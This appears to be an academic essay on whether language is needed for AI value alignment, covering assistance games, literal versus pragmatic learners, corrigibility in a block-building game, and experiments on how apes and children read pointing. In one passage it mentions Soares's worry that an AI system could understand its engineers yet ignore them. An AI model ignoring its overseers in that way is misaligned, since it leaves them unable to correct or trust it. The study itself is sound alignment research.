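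LaCroix himself treats information as only part of the problem. By the definition in his 2024 article, misalignment can arise from a wrong objective function or from gaps in information. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026), it arises along three axes: objectives, information, and principals, since different people want different things. Nyrup would reserve the name "value alignment problem" for the objectives axis. *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI*, an essay written with Tom Davidson, describes both problems as getting agents to *try* to do what we want, which makes them primarily problems of motive.

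Step 3 therefore seems too strong as a claim about alignment in general. It fits much better when a machine is already trying to serve someone but does not know what she wants. The conclusion could still follow from a weaker step 3, because if a lack of information is only one of the obstacles, and only language can remove it, then language is still necessary. So a lot depends on whether anything besides language could provide the missing information.

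### Whether only language is rich enough

The best case for step 6 is an example in which a robot has to learn when it may cross a rug. The answer depends on whether guests are coming, whether the tea is late, and whether the rug has just been cleaned. These three facts combine into 8 situations. The owner may allow or forbid crossing in each, so there are 2⁸, or 256, possible rules. If all are equally likely, one yes-or-no answer can rule out at most half of them, and the robot needs 8 answers to find the right rule. With ten facts there are 1,024 situations, and it needs 1,024 answers. Yet the owner could give the rule in one sentence, such as "Only cross if the tea is late and nobody is coming."

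That is an enormous difference, but it shows only that other channels may take far too long, not that they can't convey people's rules. A robot that expected those rules to be simple would also need fewer answers. Step 6 says that language is the richest channel, but the conclusion requires that no other channel is rich enough, and a less rich channel could still be enough.

Programming languages also have parts that can be combined, and so do settings screens with a box to tick for each condition. LaCroix uses "linguistic communication" to mean roughly natural language, but much of what he says in its favour applies to these systems too. His best answer is probably the one he gives about hand-written objectives, that somebody has to foresee what to include. A settings screen has no box for the cat that fell asleep on the rug this morning, but the owner can mention the cat.

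Evidence from children makes the case less clear. LaCroix offers children as proof that we can align the values of an intelligent being we don't fully control, and he thinks language is a large part of how parents do it. But Tomasello reports that 18-month-olds, who have only a little language, hand adults things they can't reach and open doors for people whose hands are full. Simple cooperation seems to come before much of the talking. LaCroix accepts that simple channels can align simple values, so he has to say that this early cooperation is not yet *robust* alignment.

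### How much "robust" has to carry

LaCroix never defines "robust" in his published article. If a robustly aligned machine is just one that reliably does what people want when a lot is at stake, there seem to be counterexamples to his view.

An industrial press that stops whenever a hand breaks a beam of light protects its operator very reliably without any exchange of words, even though the stakes are high. LaCroix would presumably reply that this case is too simple, and the published article does discuss complex environments and agents with complex incentives. But if "robust" means "complex enough that simple signals will not do", then the claim is true more or less by definition. A designer would want to know which jobs need more than simple signals, and the article gives no test for that.

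LaCroix claims only that each of his two arguments provides "some reason" to believe the claim, and that they at least make plausible a weaker one, that language is "highly valuable" for aligning values. The rug example strongly supports the weaker claim. But he hasn't given a reason to think that every slower or narrower channel must fail, which the stronger claim needs.

### What the view predicts

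LaCroix's claim is hard to test. He thinks large language models offer little hope for alignment because they learn the form of language without its meaning. But he also allows that a merely functional understanding of language might be enough for some alignment problems, and that a future model which understood people and was better aligned as a result would count in his favour. A fluent but misaligned model would not count against him either, since he never said language was sufficient for alignment. He would be wrong only if a machine could be robustly aligned without language, and whether a machine met that test would depend on what "robustly" means.

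Tomasello makes a riskier prediction. If reading signals takes an ability of its own, some creatures should infer goals well but fail to understand signals. Such a creature would find hidden food when someone strained to reach it, but would do no better than chance when the same person pointed to the food, even though it looked where the finger was pointing. It might learn to respond to one particular gesture with enough practice, as the mother chimpanzee did with the touch on her back, but it should fail again when the gesture meant something new.

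The prediction for machines is similar. A robot that had spent a year learning people's goals by watching them in their kitchens should be quick to help a woman who is stretching toward the honey. If she stood still and pointed instead, it should be able to follow the line of her finger to the jar but not work out what she wanted. More kitchen footage of the same kind should improve its response to stretching but not to pointing.

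## The view that cooperation turns goal inference into reading signals

Supporters of the third view think that a robot that is good at inferring goals may need only one more assumption to read signals. It has to assume that the person knows it is trying to help and chooses her actions with its response in mind. It can then interpret a gesture the same way it already interprets a reach, by inferring what she was trying to bring about.

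The helper in the doorway did this when he took into account what he would do after the woman pointed. But he had already decided that her pointing was a request. A supporter of the third view has to explain how cooperation could also lead him to interpret the gesture that way.

### A game with one goal and two players

An assistance game is a model in which a person and a machine share one goal that only the person knows. In the version that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined, chance first picks a reward function from a set of candidates and shows it to the person alone. The robot knows only how likely each candidate was. At every step both players see the situation, both act, and each sees what the other did. Both then receive the same reward, which depends on the person's reward function. They try to maximise

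E[ Σ γᵗ × R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ) ]

where s is the situation, aᴴ and aᴿ are the actions of the human and the robot, θ marks which reward function is the true one, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two problems with plain inverse reinforcement learning. First, a robot that watches someone make coffee and copies her reward function will try to get coffee for itself, when it should help her get some. Their game fixes this by making her reward the robot's payoff. Second, the method assumes the person is doing her task efficiently, but someone who makes coffee as fast as she can is a poor teacher. She would teach better by explaining the steps and showing the robot where she keeps the spare coffee.

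In their example, a person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, while a robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Suppose the robot starts out treating every θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and her θ is 0.52. If she thought only about her own two items, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. But everyone with a θ above one half would do the same, so the robot would estimate θ at 0.75 and make 90 paperclips, which are worth 46.8 to her.

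She can do better by making one of each. Her own items are then worth only 1.00, but a robot that assumes she is acting for her own sake can explain this choice only if she values the two equally, so it makes 50 of each, which are worth 50 to her. She loses 0.04 on her own items and gains 3.2 on the robot's. Making one of each is better for her whenever θ lies between about 0.45 and 0.55.

The robot in this example does not assume that she is teaching it, and nobody told her to teach. She teaches because the robot's output counts toward her own score. In an earlier model by Fern and colleagues, a machine also helps a person whose goal is hidden, but the person is treated as part of the environment and so has no reason to teach.

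Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated navigation task with two rewarding places. An expert who headed straight for the better one taught the robot little more than where that place was. A demonstration designed to be informative passed through both, and the robot learned a more accurate reward function from it.

The game assumes that the robot is willing to help. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that misalignment in AI comes entirely from the gap in information, because engineers who could describe the right reward function could program it in. This view is close to LaCroix's claim that alignment is mainly a problem of information, and it also faces Soares's worry that a system could understand its engineers and ignore them. The assumption does no harm if the question is only how a willing robot could read signals.

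### Literal and pragmatic learners

A robot could also take the teaching into account. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) describes a person who can reach her destination equally well over grass or along a pavement, while a robot watches to learn whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is allowed and she isn't thinking about the robot, she takes each route half the time. If walking on the grass is forbidden, she always takes the pavement.

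A literal learner reads actions as done for their own sake. If it starts at even odds that the grass is forbidden and sees the human on the pavement, its belief rises to 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.25), or 0.67. A pedagogic human, who chooses actions partly for what they will teach, would have crossed the grass if it were allowed, to show the learner that it was. A pragmatic learner reads actions as chosen to inform it, so when it sees her on the pavement, it becomes certain that the grass is forbidden.

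A robot that interprets a person's actions literally can become impossible to correct. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which a person and a robot are building a shape out of four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and each player will add one more, the person first. She wants one of two shapes. The squat one needs both new blocks at the side. The tall one needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Each correct block is worth 1 and each wrong block −1.

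Write b for the robot's belief that she wants the squat shape. If she does, her only good move is to the side. If she wants the tall shape, both moves are equally good and she makes each half the time. So after she places her block at the side, a literal learner's belief in the squat shape is

b / (b + ½ × (1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

If b starts at 0.25, this comes to 0.40. The robot still thinks the tall shape is more likely, so it puts its block on top and builds the wrong shape. If she had put her own block on top, the robot would have been sure she wanted the tall shape and completed it with a block at the side. She gets the tall shape whatever she does, and the same happens whenever b starts below one third.

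Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this an inference ceiling. If a person's true goal has k best actions, and a rival goal has m that include all of those k, then a literal learner's belief in the true goal can rise only to mb / (mb + k(1 − b)). Assuming a higher β, meaning a more reliable person, doesn't raise the ceiling, because the formula already describes someone who never makes a mistake.

Their way through the ceiling is to have the robot reason through four levels:

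1. H0 is a person who acts as if no robot were there.
2. R1 is a literal learner. It takes the person to be H0 and usually, though not always, makes the response that looks best to it.
3. H2 is a person who predicts how R1 would respond to each of her actions and picks the action with the best joint result.
4. R3 is a robot that takes the person to be H2.

Only R3 acts in the real world. The other three exist inside its calculation. With b at 0.25 and a β of 1 for R1, the numbers come out as follows:

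| What H2 wants | Value of a block at the side | Value of a block on top |
|---|---|---|
| Squat shape | 0.80 | −0.24 |
| Tall shape | 1.20 | 1.76 |

A person who wants the tall shape is no longer indifferent between putting her block on top and putting it at the side. If she puts it at the side, R1 is unsure of her goal and puts its own block at the side about 40 percent of the time, which spoils the tall shape. R1 makes a mistake only 12 percent of the time if she puts her block on top, because that makes her goal plain. So H2 puts her block on top if she wants the tall shape and at the side if she wants the squat one. When R3 sees a block at the side, its belief in the squat shape rises from 0.25 to 1.

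That is the result for a person who always picks the better action. If her β is 2, R3's belief reaches only 0.55. It reaches 0.86 at a β of 5 and 0.99 at 10. The method also needs R1 to be a little unreliable. If R1 always chose the response that looked best, both moves would lead to the same shape and H2 would have no reason to prefer either. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that as R1 becomes more reliable, the person has to choose more precisely for the signal to work.

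Four levels are not enough for every game, but Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that four levels give the best possible joint strategy in games they call action-separable. In these games, each goal has revealing actions that it shares with no other goal. Taking one sacrifices nothing, because it is also part of the best way to achieve the goal. The paperclip game is not action-separable, since the woman gave up 0.04 to signal her goal.

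The first condition also requires at least as many actions as goals. That is easy with two shapes, but not in most situations where people want help. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier work on assistance games mostly used around ten possible goals or fewer, such as collecting lemons or gemstones. The paper tries to scale the approach to about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. No single placement of a block could pick out one goal among so many. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave to future work the case where an action only narrows down the goals. They tested their method on the block game in simulation rather than with people.

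### The same reasoning about words

Linguists and psychologists use a very similar calculation for speech. In the rational speech act model, which Frank and Goodman published in 2012, a listener imagines a speaker choosing her words for a more literal-minded listener.

Suppose a shelf holds a large red tin, a small red tin and a small blue tin. A woman wants one of them and can say only one word. She says "red". A literal listener gives each red tin a probability of 0.50. Suppose she chooses each word in proportion to the probability that a literal listener would give the tin she wants after hearing it. If she wanted the large red tin, that probability would be 1 after "large" and 0.50 after "red", so she would say "red" one time in three. If she wanted the small red tin, it would be 0.50 after either "small" or "red", so she would say "red" half the time. A pragmatic listener therefore gives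 the small red tin a probability of 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.33), or 0.60. This probability would be higher if the speaker had a higher β.

The listener in this example considers only the words, but people also seem to consider what each person would sensibly do. If one of the red tins is at the woman's elbow, she would have picked it up herself if she wanted it, so she must mean the other.

Yun, Stacy and Gao (2021), in *The role of joint utility and pragmatic reasoning in cooperative communication*, tested this with 21 students. In each trial, the student saw five coloured shapes on a grid and knew which was the target. She could walk to it herself or send a second player one word, a colour or a shape. She believed this player was intelligent and wanted to help. Reaching the target paid 40 cents, and each step cost 5 cents. A barrier made one of the other shapes hard to reach, sometimes for her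 and sometimes for the second player.

When the barrier stood in the second player's way, he could be expected to leave that shape to her, so one word described only the target among the shapes left to him. In simple trials, the students chose that word 91.4 percent of the time, compared with 77.1 percent when the barrier was on their own side, and they decided faster. In harder trials, where even the best word fitted two of the remaining shapes, the barrier made no significant difference to the word they chose.

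Yun and colleagues also simulated a speaker based on the rational speech act model, and the barrier had the opposite effect on its choices. In the simple trials it chose the best word 17.5 percent of the time with the barrier on its own side and never with the barrier on the other side. The simulation assumed a listener who went by the words alone, so the speaker avoided any word that might send him on a long walk to the wrong shape. The students expected him to see that the long walk made no sense. This counts against that version of the model. A version whose listener considered the effort of each walk might well have matched the students better, but Yun and colleagues had not yet built one.

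### Pointing as help from someone who knows more

The four levels that solved the block game can't by themselves explain pointing. When the honey is back on the left of the shelf and the tea on the right, H0 acts as if she were alone, so she has no use for pointing in either direction. R1 therefore learns nothing from a point and responds the same way to both. H2 gains nothing by choosing one over the other, and R3 is left at 0.50. Adding more levels would not help. In the block game, the reasoning amplified a difference that the person's moves already had in their effects before anyone thought about communication, and pointing left or right has no such difference to amplify.

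The assistance game has the same gap. The two players would do equally well whether a point meant "that one" or "not that one", as long as they agreed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the best pair of strategies as the best the players could do if they coordinated before the game, and they set aside how players settle on one of several equally good pairs. So cooperation explains why the woman would want her pointing to mean something to the helper, but something else has to explain why it means the honey.

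Jiang, Stacy and colleagues (2021), in *Individual vs. Joint Perception*, assume that link and ask how a listener can use it. For example, a young hunter has noticed a broken stick on the ground and thought nothing of it. When his experienced companion points to it, the young hunter sees nothing new, but he realises at once that the stick is a trace of their prey.

Jiang and colleagues treat such a point as help from someone whose beliefs are closer to the truth. They call it Smithian helping, after Adam Smith's idea that to sympathise with someone is to put yourself in his place while keeping your own view of the facts. The guide uses the hunter's belief to predict what he will do and her own belief to judge how well it will turn out:

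U = Σ P(a | his belief) × (expected value of a | her belief)

where the sum runs over the actions a open to him. The value of pointing is U after the point minus U before it. The more valuable a point would be, the more likely she is to make it, by the same exponential rule as in the noisy-rational choice model. The hunter then works back from her point to the facts that would have made it worth making.

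Say the hunter has one arrow and thinks the animal is probably on the left. A hit is worth 100 and a miss −100. If the guide knows the animal is on the right, she can see that he is about to miss, and a gesture that made him shoot right would raise the payoff by 200. If the animal were on the left, the same gesture would lower the payoff by 200, so she would keep still. He can therefore take her gesture as a sign that something is wrong with his plan.

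This adds a way to measure what a conclusion is worth to a listener, which Sperber and Wilson's account of relevance lacked. The measure is how much the conclusion improves the result of what the listener does next.

Jiang and colleagues tested the idea in a small computer game with simulated agents. A monster called the Wumpus hides in one of three squares. A hunter starts in a corner, walks between squares sniffing for the monster's stench, and shoots once. The stench appears 85 percent of the time on squares near the monster and 15 percent elsewhere. A guide knows where the monster is, but can only choose whether to point to a stench the hunter has already smelled.

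Hunters who interpreted the pointing as help scored higher overall than hunters who ignored it. They also did better than a third group, who treated each point as if they had smelled the same stench a second time, so the gain did not come merely from giving an observation more weight.

The pointing made no significant difference when hunters lost 9 points per step, and so hurried to shoot, or when they lost only 1 and were free to explore. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that pointing is useful only when the guide can help. That is plausible, but their direct test of whether the benefit varied with the penalty for moving found no significant variation (p = 0.41). And since the guide and the hunter used the same model of each other, the game shows only that the calculation works when both sides perform it, which leaves open whether people point this way.

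Butterfill (2012), in *Interacting Mindreaders*, describes a much simpler way to reach the same response. A father is struggling to get a twin pram onto a bus when a stranger takes the front wheels, catches his eye and smiles. He can tell that she is about to join in. He also knows what he is doing and doesn't intend to stop. So he can conclude that her goal is the same as his before working out anything else about her. Butterfill calls this inference "your-goal-is-my-goal".

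Cooperating helps most when an onlooker can't see what an action is for. Suppose the stranger tips the pram in a way that seems more likely to take it off the bus than get it on. Someone watching from across the street might conclude that she wants it out of her way. But the father, because he is taking part, has a reason to think that tipping must be part of getting it on. Butterfill therefore argues that a person who can interact with others may be able to know things about them that an observer could not.

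Pointing is another action whose purpose is hard to see. Suppose someone understands reaching but doesn't know that people communicate. He is searching for food with a partner who has shown that she is ready to join in, and she points at a bucket. He looks where her finger is aimed. If he assumes that her goal is the same as his, he will mistake the gesture for something like a failed reach for the food, but he will still look in the right bucket. Butterfill suggests that, with enough experience of this kind, he might come to see how the gesture guides other people and start to use it himself.

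If this is right, a first correct response to a point does not require Tomasello's embedded intention ("he wants me to know"). A readiness to see others as partners and the habit of looking where a finger is aimed would be enough. Butterfill claims only that this path is possible in theory. He also notes that it gives the harder task to the person who points, since she has to know what the searcher is looking for. If she thinks he wants the cat when he wants the owl, he will confidently open the wrong box. The inference also fails if she is trying to draw him away from his project.

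Butterfill's inference poses a further difficulty for value learning because it starts from the receiver's own goal. A searcher can use it to work out where the honey is, but not what the pointer wants for herself. A household robot's goal is to give the woman whatever she wants, so concluding that she shares this goal doesn't help it learn what she wants. The robot would first have to learn from her other actions that she is making a honey cake, and could then use her pointing to work out which jar to bring.

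### Whether it is safer to read people literally

A robot that assumes it is being taught will sometimes be wrong. Milli and Dragan asked which mistake is worse, reading a teacher literally or reading someone who isn't teaching as if she were. They proved that in any game where both players get the same payoff, the second is at least as bad as the first. With U for the joint payoff, the full ranking is

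U(teaching, pragmatic) ≥ U(teaching, literal) ≥ U(not teaching, literal) ≥ U(not teaching, pragmatic)

where the first word in each pair describes the person and the second describes the robot.

The proof has three steps. A pragmatic robot is by definition the best partner for someone who is teaching, so replacing it with a literal one can't raise the payoff. A person teaches to get better results from a literal robot, so the payoff can't rise if she stops. And a literal robot is by definition the best partner for someone who isn't teaching, so replacing it with a pragmatic one can't raise the payoff. The proof only requires that people do no worse with a literal robot when they teach than when they don't, so they don't have to be perfectly rational.

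The block game fits the ranking. Suppose that a quarter of people want the squat shape and the robot knows this. The average payoffs are then:

| | She acts as if alone | She acts to be understood |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Pragmatic robot | 1.25 | 2.00 |

The literal robot always builds the tall shape, which is what three in four people want. The pragmatic robot builds the right shape for everyone if they act to be understood. If they don't, it builds the wrong shape for half of those who want the tall one, because they happened to put their block at the side.

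A designer has to decide which robot will do better with the people who will actually use it. The theorem doesn't settle this, because it compares two mistakes that involve different people, and part of the difference arises because someone who teaches is easier to help. In the block game, the pragmatic robot gains 0.50 with a person who acts to be understood and loses 0.25 with one who doesn't, so it does better on average if more than a third of people act to be understood.

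Milli and Dragan's evidence from people is a bigger problem for the pragmatic robot. They used data that Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 people, who moved through grids of coloured tiles toward a goal worth 10 points. Each of three colours was either safe or lost the player 2 points per tile, giving eight possible reward functions. One group earned money only for their own moves. The other group was told that a learner would watch them and then play on a different grid, and that the learner's points would be added to theirs. This second group tended to visit several safe colours and to loop over safe tiles, apparently to show the learner that those tiles were safe.

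Milli and Dragan then measured how often each kind of robot guessed the right reward function from these moves. As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. But even with people who were teaching, the literal robot did slightly better than the pragmatic one, though not significantly. The pragmatic robot did better when simulated teachers who followed the model exactly replaced the real ones.

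Real teachers evidently did not behave quite like the model. Only 70.0 percent fitted the pedagogic model better than the literal one, whereas 89.7 percent of the people who weren't teaching fitted the literal model better. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population in which 70 percent taught and the rest didn't, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90 percent but stayed above the literal robot's, which hardly changed. People must therefore have departed from the model in other ways too, and Milli and Dragan do not know how.

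Milli and Dragan gave the pragmatic robot a model that mixed the two kinds of behaviour. The model predicted people's moves much better, but the robot's guesses about their goals did not improve. They use a small example to show how a better model of behaviour can lead to worse guesses about goals. Three people have goal A and six have goal B, but the robot assumes that the two goals are equally common. One person with goal A and two with goal B take the same ambiguous action. A model that describes everyone's behaviour correctly gives even odds in all three cases. A model that exaggerates how often people with goal B take this action gives B higher odds, and so assigns the three true goals a higher joint probability (0.148 against 0.125). The second model does better because its exaggeration happens to offset the robot's false assumption that the goals are equally common.

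Milli and Dragan conclude that it may be better to build simple robots that people find easy to teach than robots that make strong assumptions about how people teach.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that the person's control matters as well as accuracy. Their pragmatic robot gives her more control, whether or not its model of her is accurate. She can get the squat shape by putting her block at the side, or the tall shape by putting it on top, whatever the robot believed beforehand. With the literal robot, no move will get her the squat shape.

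This is a good reply for someone who knows how the robot will respond or has a chance to find out. People who do worse with the pragmatic robot can fix the problem by placing a different block, but only if they realise that the robot is treating their choice as a message. They may not realise this on a first meeting, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac did not test how quickly people would learn it. How much the lost control matters also depends on how often the robot's starting belief is badly wrong, which in the block game requires a starting probability below one third for the shape the person wants.

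Good teaching helps most when there is little to learn from. Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022), in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, trained pairs of simulated robot arms, a teacher and a learner, to arrange three blocks in 35 different ways. Suppose the green and red blocks are close together, the blue one is further away, and the teacher wants to show "blue next to green". If it moves the blue block over, the learner can't tell whether the goal was to put it near the green block or the red one. A pedagogical teacher moves the green block to the blue one instead. When this kind of confusion was possible, 64 percent of the naive teacher's demonstrations were ambiguous, compared with 9 percent of the pedagogical teacher's.

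Caselles-Dupré and colleagues scored each pair by multiplying how often the learner identified the goal of a demonstration by how often it could reach the goals itself:

| Teacher and learner | 100 demonstrations per goal | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive and literal | 0.15 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Pedagogical and literal | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Naive and pragmatic | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Pedagogical and pragmatic | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

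With 100 demonstrations per goal, changing the learner helped more than changing the teacher. The pragmatic learner did far better than the literal one even when the teacher was naive. This seems to contradict Milli and Dragan because Caselles-Dupré and colleagues use "pragmatic" in a different sense. Their learner has no model of the teacher and does not assume that it is being taught, so it makes no assumption about the teacher's intentions that could be false. It earns an extra reward whenever it can infer its own goal from its own movements. This practice makes it better at interpreting demonstrations, because it interprets them by inferring what goal it would have had if it had made the same movements.

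## Apes read a reach better than a point

The three views make different predictions about an animal that is good at inferring goals but has had little practice with signals. If signals are just another kind of behaviour, the animal should learn what pointing means after seeing enough points that turn out to mark something. If it only lacks cooperation, it should understand a point as soon as it sees the one pointing as a partner. If understanding signals takes a separate ability, it should keep failing even when it looks where the finger is pointing. Apes come closest to this description, and psychologists have tested them on both skills since the 1990s.

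### Evidence that apes infer goals

In the "unwilling or unable" test, a person is supposed to give an ape food but doesn't, either because she will not or because she cannot. Call, Hare and colleagues reported in *'Unwilling' versus 'unable'* (2004) that chimpanzees, without any training, produced more behaviours and left the testing station earlier when the person was unwilling than when she was unable. The test is one of the experiments that count against a view Call and Tomasello (2008) recall once holding, that chimpanzees predict others' actions mainly from past experience.

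In *Unwilling versus unable*, Behne, Carpenter and colleagues gave infants a similar test with toys. Sometimes an adult teased the child with the toy or played with it herself, and sometimes she accidentally dropped it. Infants of 9, 12 and 18 months were more impatient when the adult was unwilling, reaching for the toy or looking away. Six-month-olds showed no sign of telling the two situations apart.

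The chimpanzee or infant gets nothing in both cases, so if it tracked only what it received, it would react the same way each time. But teasing and dropping are different movements, and an animal might have learned to expect nothing after teasing. Similar results from other tests make that explanation less plausible. *Apes' and children's understanding of cooperative and competitive motives* (Herrmann and Tomasello, 2006) cites work in which apes distinguished purposeful actions from accidents and recognised what someone was trying to do when an attempt failed.

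### A reach and a point at the same bucket

The standard test of whether an animal can use a signal is the object choice task. An experimenter hides food in one of several closed containers. A person then indicates the right container, perhaps by pointing at it, staring at it or putting a marker on top, and the ape gets one choice. With two containers, an ape that ignores the cue will be right about half the time. It would have only about a 2% chance of getting 15 or more out of 20 trials right, so a score of 15 is good evidence that an individual is using the cue.

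Apes have generally done badly at using a person's point to find food, although they want the food and, in other situations, readily turn to see what a person is looking at or pointing to. They seem to follow the line of the finger but infer nothing from it.

Herrmann and Tomasello describe an experiment, published by Hare and Tomasello in 2004, that compared pointing with reaching. When a helpful person pointed to the right container, looking back and forth between it and the chimpanzee, the chimpanzees failed to find the food. The same chimpanzees found it when a rival reached unsuccessfully for the container, although the arm looked similar in both cases. Herrmann and Tomasello favour the interpretation that a chimpanzee can tell that the rival wants what is in the container and infer that it must be something good, whereas pointing gives the chimpanzee no such goal to reason from.

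But the two people also differed in how they treated the chimpanzees. MacLean and Hare (2015), in *Bonobos and chimpanzees exploit helpful but not prohibitive gestures*, point out that the rival showed displeasure when a chimpanzee found the food, and ate the food himself when the chimpanzee chose wrongly. This may simply have made the chimpanzees more attentive. In the 2004 study, competition also improved their performance on a simple discrimination task that involved no communication. So the chimpanzees could have had trouble with the point because it was a message, because it was helpful, or because it didn't hold their attention.

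### A forbidding hand

Herrmann and Tomasello separated the first two possibilities by having a rival communicate. They tested ten chimpanzees and two bonobos at Leipzig Zoo. One experimenter first let each ape take pieces of banana from a table. On another day, a second experimenter slid the banana away whenever the ape came for it.

Each experimenter then hid a piece of banana under one of two cups, which stood on separate tables 1.2 metres apart. She called the ape's name and stretched an arm toward the cup with the food, keeping her hand 80 to 100 centimetres from it. The helper pointed with her index finger, said "Look here" in a friendly voice and glanced back and forth three times. The rival held her palm toward the cup, sternly told the ape not to take that one, then turned her back and watched on a screen. If the ape took the banana, she spun round and banged on the panel.

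The apes chose the right cup 69 percent of the time when the rival forbade it, which is well above chance. They chose it 56 percent of the time when the helper pointed to it, which guessing could easily have produced. The difference had a p-value of .045, meaning that if the two gestures were equally useful to apes, a gap at least this large would still turn up in about one experiment in 22.

The experimenter's forbidding hand was an explicit signal addressed to the ape, so these apes did not fail at all signals. They could treat the prohibition much as they would treat a reach, by working out what she wanted. She wanted them to keep away from that cup, and she probably wouldn't have bothered if it were empty. Herrmann and Tomasello suggest that apes understand plain demands on their behaviour, such as "don't", but do not understand when someone only gives them a fact and trusts them to use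 it.

The individual scores reveal more than the averages. Nine of the 12 apes scored exactly 50 percent when the helper pointed. Random guessing should have produced more varied scores, since a guesser gets exactly five out of ten only about a quarter of the time. An ape that chose the same side on every trial, however, would score exactly 50 percent, because the experimenters put the food on each side equally often. Many of these apes had probably settled into a habit like this and were ignoring the pointing. Two others, Sandra and Frodo, got nine out of ten right, which a guesser does about once in a hundred attempts. They were also the only apes that did better with the helper than with the rival.

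### Whether the apes doubted the helper

An ape might understand pointing and still ignore it, if it did not expect anyone to give away food. Herrmann and Tomasello note that chimpanzees in their natural lives mostly compete, above all over food, and that others do not regularly tell them where food is. On this account, the apes would lack the expectation of help that a reader of signals needs, according to the third view.

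That would be hard to keep up. Suppose an ape weighs two hypotheses, that the finger marks the food and that the finger has nothing to do with it. On the first, the finger is right every time, and on the second, half the time. Each trial in which the finger is right therefore doubles the odds in favour of the first. An ape that began with odds of 1 to 100 would reach about 10 to 1 after ten such trials. The apes could see the outcome of every trial, because an empty cup meant that the food was under the other one. All of them had already been through dozens of trials of this kind in other studies, with the same feedback.

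Yet the apes did not improve from the first half of the helper's trials to the second. Real animals learn more slowly than Bayes' rule predicts, so this does not rule out distrust. But it fits better with the idea that most of them never considered the first hypothesis.

Attention is an alternative explanation that is harder to rule out. Herrmann and Tomasello agree that apes may engage more deeply with a person when competing with her, and they consider this part of what they are studying. Deeper engagement would explain why a stern voice, but not a friendly one, broke the apes' habit. The stern voice's effect may have been fading, since the apes found the forbidden food 76 percent of the time in the first five trials and 61 percent in the last five, though the drop was not statistically significant.

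### Children who knew and did not choose

Herrmann and Tomasello ran a version of the experiment with 48 children, using toys and boxes. The 24-month-olds did better than chance when the adult helpfully pointed but not when she forbade a box, and the difference between the two conditions was clear (p = .003). The 18-month-olds seemed to show the reverse, as the apes had, doing better than chance when the adult forbade a box but not when she pointed.

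The younger children resemble the apes less than it seems. When Herrmann and Tomasello compared the 18-month-olds' two scores directly, they found no significant difference (p = .372). The adult also left the room before the child could search, so the child had to remember the gesture. Behne and others had earlier found that 18-month-olds could use a point that stayed in place while they searched.

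The object choice task measures what a subject does with a cue, and a subject can understand much more than its choice shows. The older children's trouble with the forbidden box is an example. Some of them were afraid to open the correct box after going up to it, or refused to take the toy once they had opened it. One child touched the forbidden box, said "here", and opened the other one. That child evidently knew where the toy was but was still scored as failing.

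### Apes that did better with a helper

MacLean and Hare tested 20 chimpanzees and 20 bonobos at two African sanctuaries and got what looks like the opposite result. In their first experiment, two pieces of banana lay in plain view, and a man held his hand about 5 centimetres from one of them. He acted as a helper for half the apes, who could eat only the piece he indicated, and as a rival for the other half, who could eat only the other piece. Apes with the helper chose correctly 69 percent of the time, while apes with the rival did so 42 percent of the time, significantly worse than chance.

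The two studies conflict less than these figures suggest. In Leipzig, the forbidding hand marked the cup with the food, so an ape drawn to the hand would choose correctly. At the sanctuaries, the same attraction would lead an ape astray, because the rival's hand marked the wrong piece. The apes took that piece 64 percent of the time in the first session, although the rival never let them eat it. They took the piece beside the helper's hand only slightly more often, 69 percent of the time. A good part of the helper's success may therefore have come from the apes' attraction to a hand next to a banana, rather than their understanding of his motives.

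MacLean and Hare then hid the food and ran the standard object choice task with a helpful point, again from about 5 centimetres away. The apes found the food 73 percent of the time, and 19 of the 40 individually scored above chance. This is serious evidence against the view that apes cannot use a point. In the first session, apes that had met the man as a helper a week before scored 79 percent, and apes that had met him as a rival scored 65 percent. The second group may have trusted him less, but they had also just spent 20 trials in which the piece he pointed at was always the wrong one, which would have taught them to avoid what he pointed at, whatever they thought of him.

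The apes' gaze gives some support to Tomasello's prediction that a creature may follow a finger without understanding it. When the food was hidden, the apes whose eyes MacLean and Hare could track looked first at the indicated container 89 percent of the time. In those trials, they chose that container 78 percent of the time and the other one the rest of the time.

### Asking an ape to fetch something

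If apes fail to use points meant to help them because they do not expect help, they might do better when the person wants something for herself. A request is also closer to what a value learner has to understand. In *Dogs (Canis familiaris), but Not Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes), Understand Imperative Pointing*, Kirchhofer, Zimmermann and colleagues (2012) put two everyday objects, such as a rope and a hose, within reach of a chimpanzee but out of reach of a person. The person pointed from about 2.4 metres away at the object she wanted, and gave the chimpanzee a treat in exchange for it. Because the objects were in full view, a chimpanzee could not mistakenly think she meant a container rather than its contents.

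The 20 chimpanzees brought the right object in an average of 8.15 out of 16 trials, almost exactly chance, and no individual chimpanzee beat chance. They understood that the person asking wanted an object, since they handed over whatever they had picked in about 96 percent of trials. Pet dogs did much better at the same task. Whether a familiar keeper or a stranger asked made no significant difference to the chimpanzees at one of the two sites.

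This result counts against Herrmann and Tomasello's 2006 account. They thought that apes understand simple demands such as "Give me the apple", but the apes here did not understand one. Kirchhofer and colleagues reply that the task was still cooperative. They also suggest that a point requires the receiver to work out two things, what the person means and why she is drawing attention to it, and that chimpanzees struggle when they need both. A simpler possibility is that the chimpanzees were content to fetch either object at random, since that still earned them a treat half the time.

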